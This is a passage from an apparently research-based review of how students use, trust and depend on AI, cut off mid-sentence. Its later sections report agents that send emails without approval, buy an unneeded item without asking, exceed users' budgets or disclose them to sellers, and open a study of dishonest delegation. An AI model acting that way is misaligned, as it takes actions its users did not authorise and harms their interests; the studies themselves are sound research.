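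There was also a gap for emails to a professor or teaching assistant. Dan suggests that students worry about tone and accountability, but when asked about their concerns, students most often answered "none". The listed concerns covered wrong information, misconduct and weaker critical thinking, so students who were afraid of sounding fake had no matching option.

The findings on brainstorming essay ideas are harder to interpret. Dan lists it in one passage among the tasks students strongly wanted help with, and in another among those they neither wanted AI to do nor used it for. Students' main worry about using AI to brainstorm was losing the ability to think critically.

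No task in the audit combined low desire with high use, and Dan concludes that students don't use AI more than they are comfortable with. This conclusion is too strong, because the analysis left out 13 of the 57 respondents who rarely or never used AI, and because averages hide any individual who uses it more than she would like. The question about use also asked students to judge how capable AI was, which is separate from how much they used it.

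Other students say they use AI more than is good for them. In 刘 and colleagues' poll, 49 percent said they habitually turned to AI when they met a problem and were unwilling to work it out themselves. One British student told the pollsters, "I'm not using my brain at all."

*Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and their teachers at German universities split six academic tasks with AI. Just over 110 people in each group rated each task on a slider from "100% me" to "100% AI". On average, students rated the AI's contribution 15.7 points higher than teachers did. The difference was largest for looking up information (24.1 points) and writing (19.3 points). The 5.0-point difference for translation could be due to chance.

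Each group also guessed the other's answers, with a bonus for accuracy, and the typical guess about delegation missed by 25.9 points. Albers and colleagues describe this as overestimation, but their calculation ignores whether each guess was too high or too low. If teachers' true average were 30, and half the students guessed 10 while the other half guessed 50, the average miss would be 20 points even though the average guess would be exactly right.

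The guesses give better support for overestimation. Students assumed that teachers delegated about as much as students did, which would make their guesses roughly 16 points too high. Teachers guessed that students delegated a great deal. The researchers count this as an error because it exceeded what students reported about themselves, so their conclusion depends on students having answered truthfully.

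### What students admit and what they say of others

There are good reasons to doubt that they always do. In September 2026, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon surveyed 1,003 US college students about their own use of AI and their peers'. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives these results for the national sample:

| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
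|---|---|---|
| Copying AI text into assignments with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |
| Getting problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Creating outlines | 35% | 50% |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

The gap is widest for the uses that look most like cheating, and there is none for asking the AI to explain something. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon suspect the gap arises partly because students hide their own misuse and partly because they overestimate their classmates' misuse.

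A third possibility is that both columns are accurate. If 8 percent of students copy AI text, the chance that at least one of nine random classmates does so is 1 − 0.92⁹, or about 53 percent. Half of students thinking of nine classmates could then truthfully say that their peers copy. But by the same arithmetic, more than 99.9 percent should say that their peers use AI to explain concepts, and only 58 percent did. So students don't seem to have answered yes whenever at least one classmate fit, at least for harmless uses. They may still have done so for cheating, because a blatant case is easier to remember.

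An earlier survey avoided this ambiguity by asking about the average student. The Hechinger Report describes an anonymous questionnaire in which 60 percent of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates said they used AI tools, while 90 percent believed that the average student there did. One conspicuous classmate therefore can't explain the 30-point gap, which appeared even though the answers were anonymous.

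The 8 percent who admit to copying is best read as a minimum. The 50 percent counts students who hold a belief about their peers, so it is not an estimate of how many students copy, or a maximum. The order of the questions adds some uncertainty, because students answered about their peers before themselves, according to Dartmouth (2026), the college where both researchers work. Students who had just said that copying is common might find it easier to admit to it, or might prefer to set themselves apart from their peers.

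If teachers' guesses in the German study were more accurate than students' own reports, the teachers misjudged their students less than the paper concludes. Another questionnaire could not determine which were more accurate.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which students used ChatGPT through monitored accounts. An AI model labelled 49 percent of the conversations as augmentation, in which the chatbot supports the student's own work, and 26 percent as automation, in which the chatbot does the work. Another 18 percent mixed the two, so about 44 percent involved some automation.

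Students report the same order. Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at a selective US college and found that they mainly reported using AI to augment their learning, through explanations and feedback, though they also automated tasks such as writing essays. The logs can't show how many students understate the automation, because they count conversations rather than people, and the students were working on a task set by researchers. A better check would compare each student's survey answers with their own logs from a normal term.

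Students' beliefs about their peers may affect how they use AI even when those beliefs are wrong. In the US sample, 39 percent of students felt they had to use AI because their peers did, compared with 14 percent of students about to start at Dartmouth, according to Dartmouth. If students overestimate how much their classmates copy, some of them are handing over work to keep up with classmates who do the work themselves.

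### Plans, messages and company

Outside coursework, students often use AI to organise their lives. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 41 percent reported using it for personal or work life management, such as scheduling and routine tasks. Szumski, Dziembek and Kuczera (2025) surveyed 104 management students in Poland for *Popularity and usefulness of artificial intelligence tools*. The main benefit they named outside study and work was planning and organising everyday life (31 percent), just ahead of finding information (29 percent).

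Most of this planning help is probably advice. Nearly all of the Polish students had used a chatbot in the previous month, but only 8 percent had used a dedicated AI scheduling tool, and 2 percent had used software that automates a sequence of tasks. A student who asks a chatbot for a revision timetable still has to put the sessions in her calendar. But the survey took place in 2025, and agents that can edit a calendar have since become much more capable.

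Students also distinguish between getting help with a message and letting AI handle the relationship. In the Polish survey, 28 percent had used an AI email assistant in the past month, and students ranked such assistants third among 16 kinds of tool for usefulness at work. Yet when Szumski and colleagues asked how far AI should replace employees in seven areas, collaboration and communication came last, at 1.79 out of 5, compared with 3.79 for file management. Communication ranked near the top in the American scenario survey of 2026, but those scenarios were about drafting messages and booking appointments, which is a much smaller step than replacing a colleague.

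Fewer students use AI for company or emotional support. In the British survey, 15 percent had used it for friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness, and 8 percent had used an AI-only counselling or therapy service. Among American teenagers, 16 percent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Black teenagers were more likely to have sought that support, at 21 percent compared with roughly one in ten Hispanic or White teenagers.

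These categories are so broad that a student who asked how to word a complaint to her landlord could tick the same answer in the British survey as one who talks to a chatbot every night because she has nobody else. Of the British students, 21 percent said AI made them feel less lonely, 20 percent said more lonely, and 59 percent saw no difference. Some described it as company ("It's like having a friend close by"), while others said it encouraged people to study alone. Stephenson and Armstrong found no apparent link between how often students felt lonely and whether they thought AI had affected their loneliness. Students were judging the effect on themselves, though, and it is hard for them to know how lonely they would have been without a chatbot.

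McClain and colleagues found that 58 percent of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting help with schoolwork from a chatbot, but only 18 percent with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one. Many parents also don't know that their teenager uses chatbots. While 64 percent of teenagers said they used them, only 51 percent of parents said their teenager did.

Whitford reports that 63 percent of the US college sample said they would never rely on AI for decisions about their health, and 55 percent said the same of decisions about their personal or social lives. These students may still confide in chatbots a good deal. A student can tell a chatbot about a falling-out with her flatmate, ask for advice, and still decide for herself whether to move out.

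### Are the young more willing than older adults?

In the German comparison, students delegated more to AI than teachers did. The students were also younger (26.7 years old on average, compared with 39.2), which fits the common view that young people hand over more, but the difference could also come from the work each group does. Someone who has written lectures for 15 years may be faster without AI, and a student facing an unfamiliar topic has more reason to ask for help.

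Age alone doesn't easily account for the result on translation. Teachers used AI for it more often than students did, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Albers and colleagues don't explain this exception. Teachers may simply have more to translate, in which case some of the other differences may also reflect the tasks each group has to do.

The YouGov poll found that young people are more likely to have used AI in some personal ways, such as confiding in a chatbot. However, they don't appear to have unusual faith in its abilities. McClain and colleagues found that teenagers, like adults, generally expect AI to do worse than people at a range of jobs. For example, 47 percent of teenagers thought it would make worse hiring decisions, and 15 percent thought it would make better ones. Teaching a skill was the only job on the list where more teenagers favoured AI than favoured people, by 34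 percent to 26 percent.

Age may also matter less than what a person studies. Across 24 opinion questions, differences between fields of study at Dartmouth were twice as large as differences between class years. For example, 70 percent of science students said AI deepened their understanding, compared with 48 percent in the arts and humanities. Class years cover too narrow an age range to show much about age in general, but the result does show that treating young people as one group hides a lot of variation by field.

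A fair test would give younger and older adults the same tasks and compare people who use AI equally often. Otherwise, the effect of experience could be mistaken for an effect of age, since frequent users in the YouGov poll were far more willing to let AI act unsupervised. Dan's audit included students from 18 to over 40, but its 44 participants are too few to compare by age.

Young people's enthusiasm may also be cooling. Between the 2025 and 2026 British surveys, the share of students who used AI to generate text fell from 64 to 56 percent, and the share who said they used it to save time fell from 51 to 45 percent. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that students may be growing more sceptical as they get to know AI, though they also suspect that some have moved to more specialised tools. Other answers are evidence against growing scepticism. The share of students put off by false results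 fell from 51 to 35 percent, the share put off by the risk of being accused of cheating fell from 53 to 42 percent, and the share who had put AI text straight into assessed work rose by half.

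## How trust forms, and why people rely on AI they distrust

Students can come to trust AI less without handing it any less work, because trust is only one of the things that decide whether a person uses a system. In a model that Lee and See took from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so circumstances can change reliance without changing trust. For example, a student may use a system she distrusts if the alternatives are slower or more embarrassing.

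### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the evidence behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably it has worked so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that. A student can see a chatbot's performance when a quiz she used it for comes back marked, but not when it summarises a chapter she hasn't read. She sees very little of the process, because any explanation the chatbot gives of its answer is also output and may be wrong too. The purpose is clear for a tutoring program that her university built for one course, and much less clear for a general chatbot.

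People infer what they haven't seen for themselves. After a month of good answers, a student may assume that the AI's method is sound and trust it on a task where she has never checked its work. Lee and See argue that trust is more fragile when it rests on one kind of evidence than when it rests on several. That would help explain why a failure sometimes destroys trust in a machine and sometimes barely reduces it.

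In their review *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) compared 127 studies of people working with automated systems and found three layers of variation in trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines. Zhang and colleagues, who applied the model to self-driving cars, link it to culture, age and gender. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from experience with the system and from what the person has heard about it.

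Older evidence that Lee and See collected suggests that people who readily trust others are no more gullible than the rest. In one experiment with automation whose reliability stayed constant, people who scored high for complacency caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

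In the programming experiment by Pitts and colleagues, learned trust seems to have mattered more than students' prior attitudes. The number of bad recommendations students followed, out of six, correlated significantly with their trust in the chatbot afterwards (0.44), but not with their earlier trust in AI or their worries about it. Pitts and colleagues suspect a loop in which each error a student accepts without noticing leaves her more satisfied and less careful. They can't confirm this because they measured trust in the chatbot only once, at the end. The small sample could also have hidden a modest effect of earlier trust or worry.

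### When people see a machine fail

Errors that people do notice can have the opposite effect. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 people, comparing a statistical model with a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had done, using details from their applications. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true result each time, some made the forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more rounds, with a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

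Relying on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had received no feedback on either forecaster's accuracy. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both forecasters' results saw the model outperform the human, yet they were still among the people least likely to choose it.

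In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found across six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included making estimates about a picture and forecasting how popular a song would be or whether people would be attracted to each other. Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

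The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants who had received no feedback on accuracy also had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70). Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice most of Dietvorst's participants faced. In the one experiment where the alternative was a stranger's forecast, people were more willing to bet on the model. People may therefore trust a machine at first and lose that trust after seeing it fail, especially if they would otherwise rely on themselves.

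Averages can also hide firm individual preferences. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that, across a range of settings, people who had to choose between a human and an algorithm split about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, while many others did not change their preference.

Trust also depends on the kind of task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that making a task seem more objective raised their trust.

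### Do chatbots fit the pattern?

Recent evidence on language models most clearly supports the idea that trust depends on the task. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 psychology and nursing undergraduates in Colombia whom they would turn to in each of 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults most often (35 percent), followed by AI (28 percent) and peers (25 percent). A clustering program grouped the situations by the students' answers. In one group of nine situations, students chose AI 73.8 percent of the time.

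Grouping situations by students' answers is bound to put the ones where AI was popular together, so the high percentage alone means little. It is more useful to know that these situations were mainly factual, while students mostly chose people for the social and moral ones. A student might ask a chatbot when the light bulb was invented but talk to a friend about wanting revenge. The students did not rate how objective each situation seemed, so this tests the idea only indirectly.

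Aversion after an error is harder to find among chatbot users. Many students keep using chatbots even though they know chatbots invent things. One reason may be that Dietvorst's participants had to use the model for all ten rounds or not at all, whereas a student can keep only the good parts of a chatbot's draft. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, and a student editing a draft has at least that much control.

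Unlike Dietvorst's participants, chatbot users also seldom get the correct answer right after each reply. A closer test would have students watch a chatbot and a classmate answer the same questions, show them the mistakes each made, and let them choose which one to rely on in a paid round.

### Trusting the teacher but asking the chatbot

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) studied why students use AI they doubt. They asked eight computer science graduate students to think aloud while comparing pairs of explanations of electrical circuits, one from a person and one from an AI system. Some explanations were deliberately wrong. The students first judged pairs without labels, then saw correct labels in one round and swapped labels in another. The researchers also interviewed them about where they went for help in their own studies.

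The students trusted teaching staff more than AI. They said teaching assistants knew the subject and where students struggle. But the students avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent or didn't want to be a bother. They doubted AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but used it more because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another reported using it "way more than I probably should".

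Eight interviews can show a motive but not how common it is. The researchers also didn't observe whom the students asked for help in an ordinary week, so the evidence for a gap between trust and reliance comes from what students said about their habits.

Pal and colleagues argue that trust and reliance may operate independently, with trust coming from competence and reliance from convenience and social barriers to asking for help. This separation comes partly from their definition of trust, which includes respect for a teaching assistant's knowledge but treats fear of being judged as a separate social barrier. Lee and See's definition covers any situation in which a person could be harmed, and embarrassment is a harm. By that definition, a student may trust a teaching assistant to know the answer but not to take a basic question kindly.

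It can be reasonable to rely on the less trusted source. Suppose a student thinks a teaching assistant would be right 95 percent of the time and a chatbot 80 percent of the time. If the teaching assistant can't reply before the work is due, the chatbot may be the better choice, provided she can spot most of its wrong answers.

### Deferred trust

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas propose a different explanation for students' use of AI, "deferred trust", in which people who distrust other people rely on AI instead because it seems more neutral or competent. To test this, they trained models to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular. Students who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

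The three models made weak predictions, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They classified 61 to 71 percent of answers correctly, while always guessing "AI" in the group of nine factual situations would have been correct 73.8 percent of the time. A fourth model did better (0.74) at identifying the cluster of students who chose AI most, but those students chose it 32.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.3 percent for the whole sample.

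The study's design could also produce this pattern without any transfer of trust. Students had to pick one of five options: peers, adults, priests, a chatbot or a voice assistant. Those who avoided the human options had only the last two left, so low trust in people would raise the AI's share even if it didn't change students' opinion of AI. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a random half of the students a reason to doubt a human adviser, then measuring whether they trusted a chatbot more than the other half did.

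The students in Colombia did not distrust people in general. Their average trust was 3.67 for adults, 3.58 for peers and 3.16 for AI. Deferred trust may still describe a minority of students, such as one whose teacher once mocked her question, but these results don't show how large a minority.

### Depending on AI and wishing to depend less

A larger survey suggests that many students are uneasy about how much they use AI. In *Addicted to AI*, Jiang and Wang (2026) surveyed 565 people in teacher-training programmes in China, all of whom had used generative AI. Respondents rated each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 5 or more as agreement.

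| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI has become an indispensable part of my learning | 79% |
| AI's answers are generally accurate | 71% |
| My first reaction to a task is to ask AI | 54% |
| I hand tasks to AI first even when I could do them | 44% |
| I worry that reliance will erode my teaching ability | 44% |
| I hope to reduce my dependence on AI | 47% |

Of the trainees, 79 percent called AI indispensable and 47 percent hoped to depend on it less, so at least 26 percent must have said both. The table doesn't show whether the 44 percent who hand over tasks they could do themselves also hope to depend on AI less. Because 44 and 47 percent add up to less than 100, the two groups could be entirely different people.

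These trainees are not typical of students everywhere. They forwarded the questionnaire to one another on the messaging app WeChat, 96 percent were in a single province, and 60.5 percent were in their first year. Jiang and Wang also interviewed five of them. All five used AI routinely, even one who had caught fabricated citations and considered only 20 to 30 percent of AI output usable. Another used it to save time: "Writing it myself takes over an hour; with AI, five minutes."

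Jiang and Wang then tested which traits went with a higher score for dependency, which they measured with four statements about behaviour. Impulsivity had the strongest link (a standardised coefficient of 0.40), followed by attachment to AI as if it were a person (0.28). Confidence in one's own AI skills went with slightly less dependency (−0.19). The coefficient for trust was 0.11 and not statistically significant.

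The test was too weak to establish that trust and reliance are separate, though the result appears to support that idea. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 37 percent chance of detecting a link as small as the one they found. Before they accounted for the other traits, trust did correlate with dependency, at 0.41.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a stronger link in another survey, *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence*. They analysed 360 of 739 questionnaires from Chinese students, discarding the rest because of rushed, repetitive or inconsistent answers. Trust correlated with dependence at 0.60. The link remained (0.455) after controlling for how far students felt that AI increased their abilities and how far they saw it as a threat.

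In both surveys, students who trust AI more also report more dependence on it, so the results differ less than the conclusions do. Jiang and Wang's model controlled for impulsivity and attachment, but the model by Zhu and colleagues did not, so some of the link that Zhu and colleagues attributed to trust may be due to those traits. The surveys also used different scales. One trust item in the later survey was whether AI could provide "valuable support in most situations", which is close to whether it is useful. A student could agree with that and still doubt most of what AI tells her about her essay topic.

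The survey results suggest that trust probably plays some part in reliance. Convenience could also play a large part, since even a correlation of 0.60 means that the measures of trust and reliance share only 36 percent of their variation.

### Would more scepticism help?

If students use AI mainly because it is quick and private, warning them about its mistakes may not make them use it less. Many already know it makes mistakes, and the programming students who were more worried about AI at the start did not follow significantly fewer of its bad recommendations.

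In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, however, students who saw AI as more of a threat reported less dependence (a correlation of −0.32), and a weaker link remained after controlling for trust. Warnings might therefore reduce dependence if they make students fear for their own learning as well as doubt the answers. But Zhu and colleagues surveyed students only once, and the causation could run the other way, because someone who depends on AI every day has a reason to play down its dangers.

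Scepticism could also lead students to read a chatbot's answers more critically without changing how often they use it. In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, students who trusted the chatbot less at the end had been better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones (−0.30). A university that measured only hours of use would miss such an improvement.

A university that wants students to ask people more often would probably have to make asking easier. Pal and colleagues suggest anonymous ways to ask staff questions, and chatbots that help a student turn her confusion into a question for office hours. They also propose that chatbots deliberately leave gaps for students to fill in with a classmate or teaching assistant. That seems less promising, since a student who values speed and privacy could ask another chatbot to fill the gap. The researchers have not yet tested these ideas.

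Jiang and Wang would instead train students to pause before delegating, because impulsivity had the strongest link with dependency in their survey. That this training would help is also a hypothesis, and students may find it hard to pause when an assignment is due soon.

### Addiction, attachment or ordinary delegation?

All of these findings depend on questionnaires that score "AI dependence". Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, more than half of them about college or university students. They found that researchers used similar names for three different things: addiction or compulsive use, handing over too much thinking, and emotional dependence on a chatbot.

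The questions often did not match what the studies set out to measure. Dagnino and colleagues read the questions and sorted the studies again by what the questions appeared to measure. Of seven studies meant to measure excessive reliance on AI for thinking, only two used questions that clearly did so, and three used questions about addiction. Of six studies meant to measure emotional dependence, only one used questions that matched. This sorting rests on the reviewers' own judgement, but it is believable because researchers had adapted some of the scales from questionnaires on social media, smartphones and computers. One study borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

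One questionnaire mixes all three ideas in a single score. Its questions covered whether people found it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, whether it was like an intimate friend, and whether they always preferred it for finding information. A lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every night and a librarian who has found it faster than a search engine could both score highly, for different reasons.

The mixture also complicates research on trust. The reviewers found that one scale's measure of "functional dependence" largely reflected trust in the AI's output, so a study that used it to test whether trust leads to dependence would partly be comparing trust with itself.

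The scales do seem to detect some real distress. In four studies that measured addiction or compulsive use, people with higher scores also reported more depression. The review can't establish whether the depression came first, and a depressed student may turn to a chatbot because she finds it hard to face other people. The review's search ended in July 2025, so it does not assess the two Chinese surveys from 2026.

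Its main criticism still applies to them. Dagnino and colleagues warn against treating "adaptive delegation" as an illness, and compare it with relying on a calculator or a search engine. They would call use problematic only if it causes real impairment, loss of control or distress. One item from Zhu and colleagues is about whether tasks become more difficult without AI, which would be true of almost any useful tool.

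The statement accepted by 44 percent of the trainee teachers has a similar weakness. Giving AI a task that one could do oneself is simply delegation. A trainee who lets it format a worksheet may have more time to think about the lesson. The 47 percent who hoped to depend on AI less come closer to describing a problem, but people often want to cut down on habits that do little harm. A better questionnaire would ask whether trainees had tried to use AI less, what happened when they did, and which tasks they could no longer do without it.

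## When the AI acts on a person's behalf

A trainee teacher who has a chatbot format a worksheet can check it before her pupils see it. If an agent formats the worksheet and emails it to the class, her pupils may spot a mistake before she does. People who ask a chatbot a question mainly have to judge whether the answer is good, but those who let an agent send messages, make bookings or payments, or edit files must also judge whether it should act at all, often before they know exactly what it will do.

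### Five tasks, one of them an email

Pochampally and colleagues studied this judgement with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can write files, run commands and send messages. All 20 of their students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. Each student gave it the same five tasks, in the same order, in a session of about 45 minutes. The agent had to find the tuition deadline, email a professor, plan two days of work, compare three internship offers and check an assignment before submission. The last of these meant identifying the final version and saying whether anything was missing. The documents were invented, and the email went to a test account.

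After each task, students rated seven things from 1 to 5: how well the agent had succeeded, how far they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, how useful it was, how well they had understood what it would do, whether they wanted it to ask before acting, and whether they wanted to check the result by hand. These are the averages for four of the seven:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
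|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Email to professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Internship comparison | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Submission check | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The researchers classed the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, since a student who hands in the wrong file may lose marks. Yet students trusted the agent about as much with this check as with the schedule, and they cared less about it asking first than they did for any other task. The researchers classed the email as having only moderate stakes, but students trusted the agent significantly less with it than with any other task except the schedule. They also wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any of the other four tasks.

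Pochampally and colleagues think the difference is that another person reads the email and nobody can unsend it. In the submission check, the agent only named a file, which the student could open before handing anything in.

Five tasks are too few to isolate that cause, because the email differed from the submission check in several ways. It was an action rather than advice, and it could embarrass the student in front of someone who grades her. It was also the task the agent did worst, which may explain some of the lost trust. Poor quality is a less convincing explanation for why students wanted to be asked. The agent did second worst on the schedule and very well on the tuition search, yet students wanted to be asked less about the schedule than about the search.

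Students' wish to check results by hand did not differ significantly between tasks. They seem to have wanted a chance to stop the email more than extra checking in general.

The sample was 20 computing students on one campus, and a single question measured each attitude. Because the order was fixed, some of the differences could come from practice or fading novelty. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent emails without showing them first, so an agent that showed users a draft might have produced a much smaller gap. Pochampally and colleagues did not test other groups, but they plausibly expect less technical people, and students writing to a real professor, to want even more control.

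### Regretting an act that went well

All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. Many thought the email itself was fine. One student called sending it unchecked risky, but wrote that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the person accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without their authorisation.

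If the agent emails a professor and names the wrong assignment, the student has reason to trust it less, and a more accurate agent would solve her problem. If she finds a new file in her folder and can't work out why the agent put it there, a clearer account of what the system did would help. Researchers who studied pilots called this automation surprise. In a case of delegation regret, the email is accurate and she knows what happened, but she had wanted to sleep on it or add that she had been ill, so she needed a chance to stop the agent before it sent the email.

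The students' comments do not always fit these distinctions. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, which the researchers also treat as delegation regret. But one student complained that the agent created the file and "failed to mention" it, which sounds more like automation surprise.

It is also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority with the email, since the task was to draft *and send* it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message, but still thought it should have paused in case there was something to add or leave out. That is reasonable, because nobody can approve wording that does not exist yet. But students had requested some of the "unauthorised" acts, and regretted having no chance to decide again once the text was ready.

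None of the seven ratings measured regret. The evidence for it comes from students' wish to be asked and from their written comments, many of which were answers to a question about what had been most confusing or risky. That question encourages people to find a risk. It would be a stronger test to ask students a day later whether they would take the email back if they could, and to compare agents that show a draft with agents that don't.

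### Plans that look right

A preview helps only if the person can spot its flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 adults from an online research platform. An agent built on GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, helped them with six simulated everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The plans for the first three tasks had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

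The currency task shows how easily people can miss a flaw in a plan. The instructions were to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Of the people who couldn't edit the plan, 80 to 89 percent said they trusted it to give the right outcome, but none of them got it. Of those who could edit it, only 10 to 13 percent got the right outcome.

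The other flawed plans are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. But most people who trusted the credit card plan were trusting one that worked, since the agent got the right result 78 percent of the time when it carried out that plan alone.

Taking part did not make people's trust more accurate, and its effect on the results depended on the task. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people check each action raised the share of correct results from 6 to 23 percent. For the alarm, the plan was already right, and letting people edit it lowered the share of correct results from 95 to 75 percent. Over all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54 percent of the time working alone and 56 percent when people could change both the plan and the actions, a difference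 that could easily be due to chance. Those who intervened also reported a heavier mental load and less confidence.

Participants in this study by He and colleagues mostly believed the plans with subtle errors. The paper uses "mistrust" to mean trust in a wrong plan, but Pochampally and colleagues cite it as evidence that people distrust such plans.

Current agents make far fewer mistakes than one built on GPT-3.5, so these success rates are out of date. The currency flaw was also specific to this system. A tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step, but a sensible person would see nothing odd in the plan. Such flaws could still be hard to spot with newer models, because judging a plan requires some idea of how the agent will interpret each line. An email draft is easier to judge because the student can read the same words her professor will read.

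### Bad bargains that look fair

When an agent negotiates, its user may see the finished deal and still not know whether it was a good one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this on 69 of its employees in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded the goods with one another for a week, with a budget of $100 per person. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal, which Anthropic says is not how people should use agents in practice.

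The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, a coin toss decided whether each person's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

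The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. They may have cared more about which items they got than about a couple of dollars, so the result doesn't prove they would overlook a larger loss.

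Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly improve its prices, so someone with a weaker agent couldn't easily compensate with better instructions, at least in a friendly market among colleagues. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake it would have avoided by asking him first.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran simulations with older models but more money at stake. Agents bargained over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and property, with five different budgets for each. Compared with a market where both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers who switched to a weaker model paid 1.1 to 2.1 percent more, and sellers who switched earned 6.9 to 14.1 percent less. These percentages compare average payments of well over a million dollars, so they mostly reflect the most expensive items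 and are a poor guide to what a student would lose on a second-hand laptop.

The agents also sometimes exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so 11.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for the model that overspent least often. Others stayed within budget but stopped negotiating once the price fell below it, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Some agents revealed the budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. A student who tells her agent she can spend up to $1,000 may therefore pay more than if she had said $700.

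Most of this evidence comes from experiments, but agents have begun to bargain for real customers. One haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

### When the user prefers not to spell it out

Delegation regret arises when an agent does something its user did not mean to authorise. Conversely, a user may want a result that requires some dishonesty and prefer to leave the dishonesty to the agent. For example, a student could tell an agent to fill in the timesheet for her campus job so that "it comes out well" without asking it to invent hours.

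Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls and had to report them, earning one cent for a reported one, two for a two and so on up to six. Anyone could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the rest gave the job to a simple program in one of three ways:

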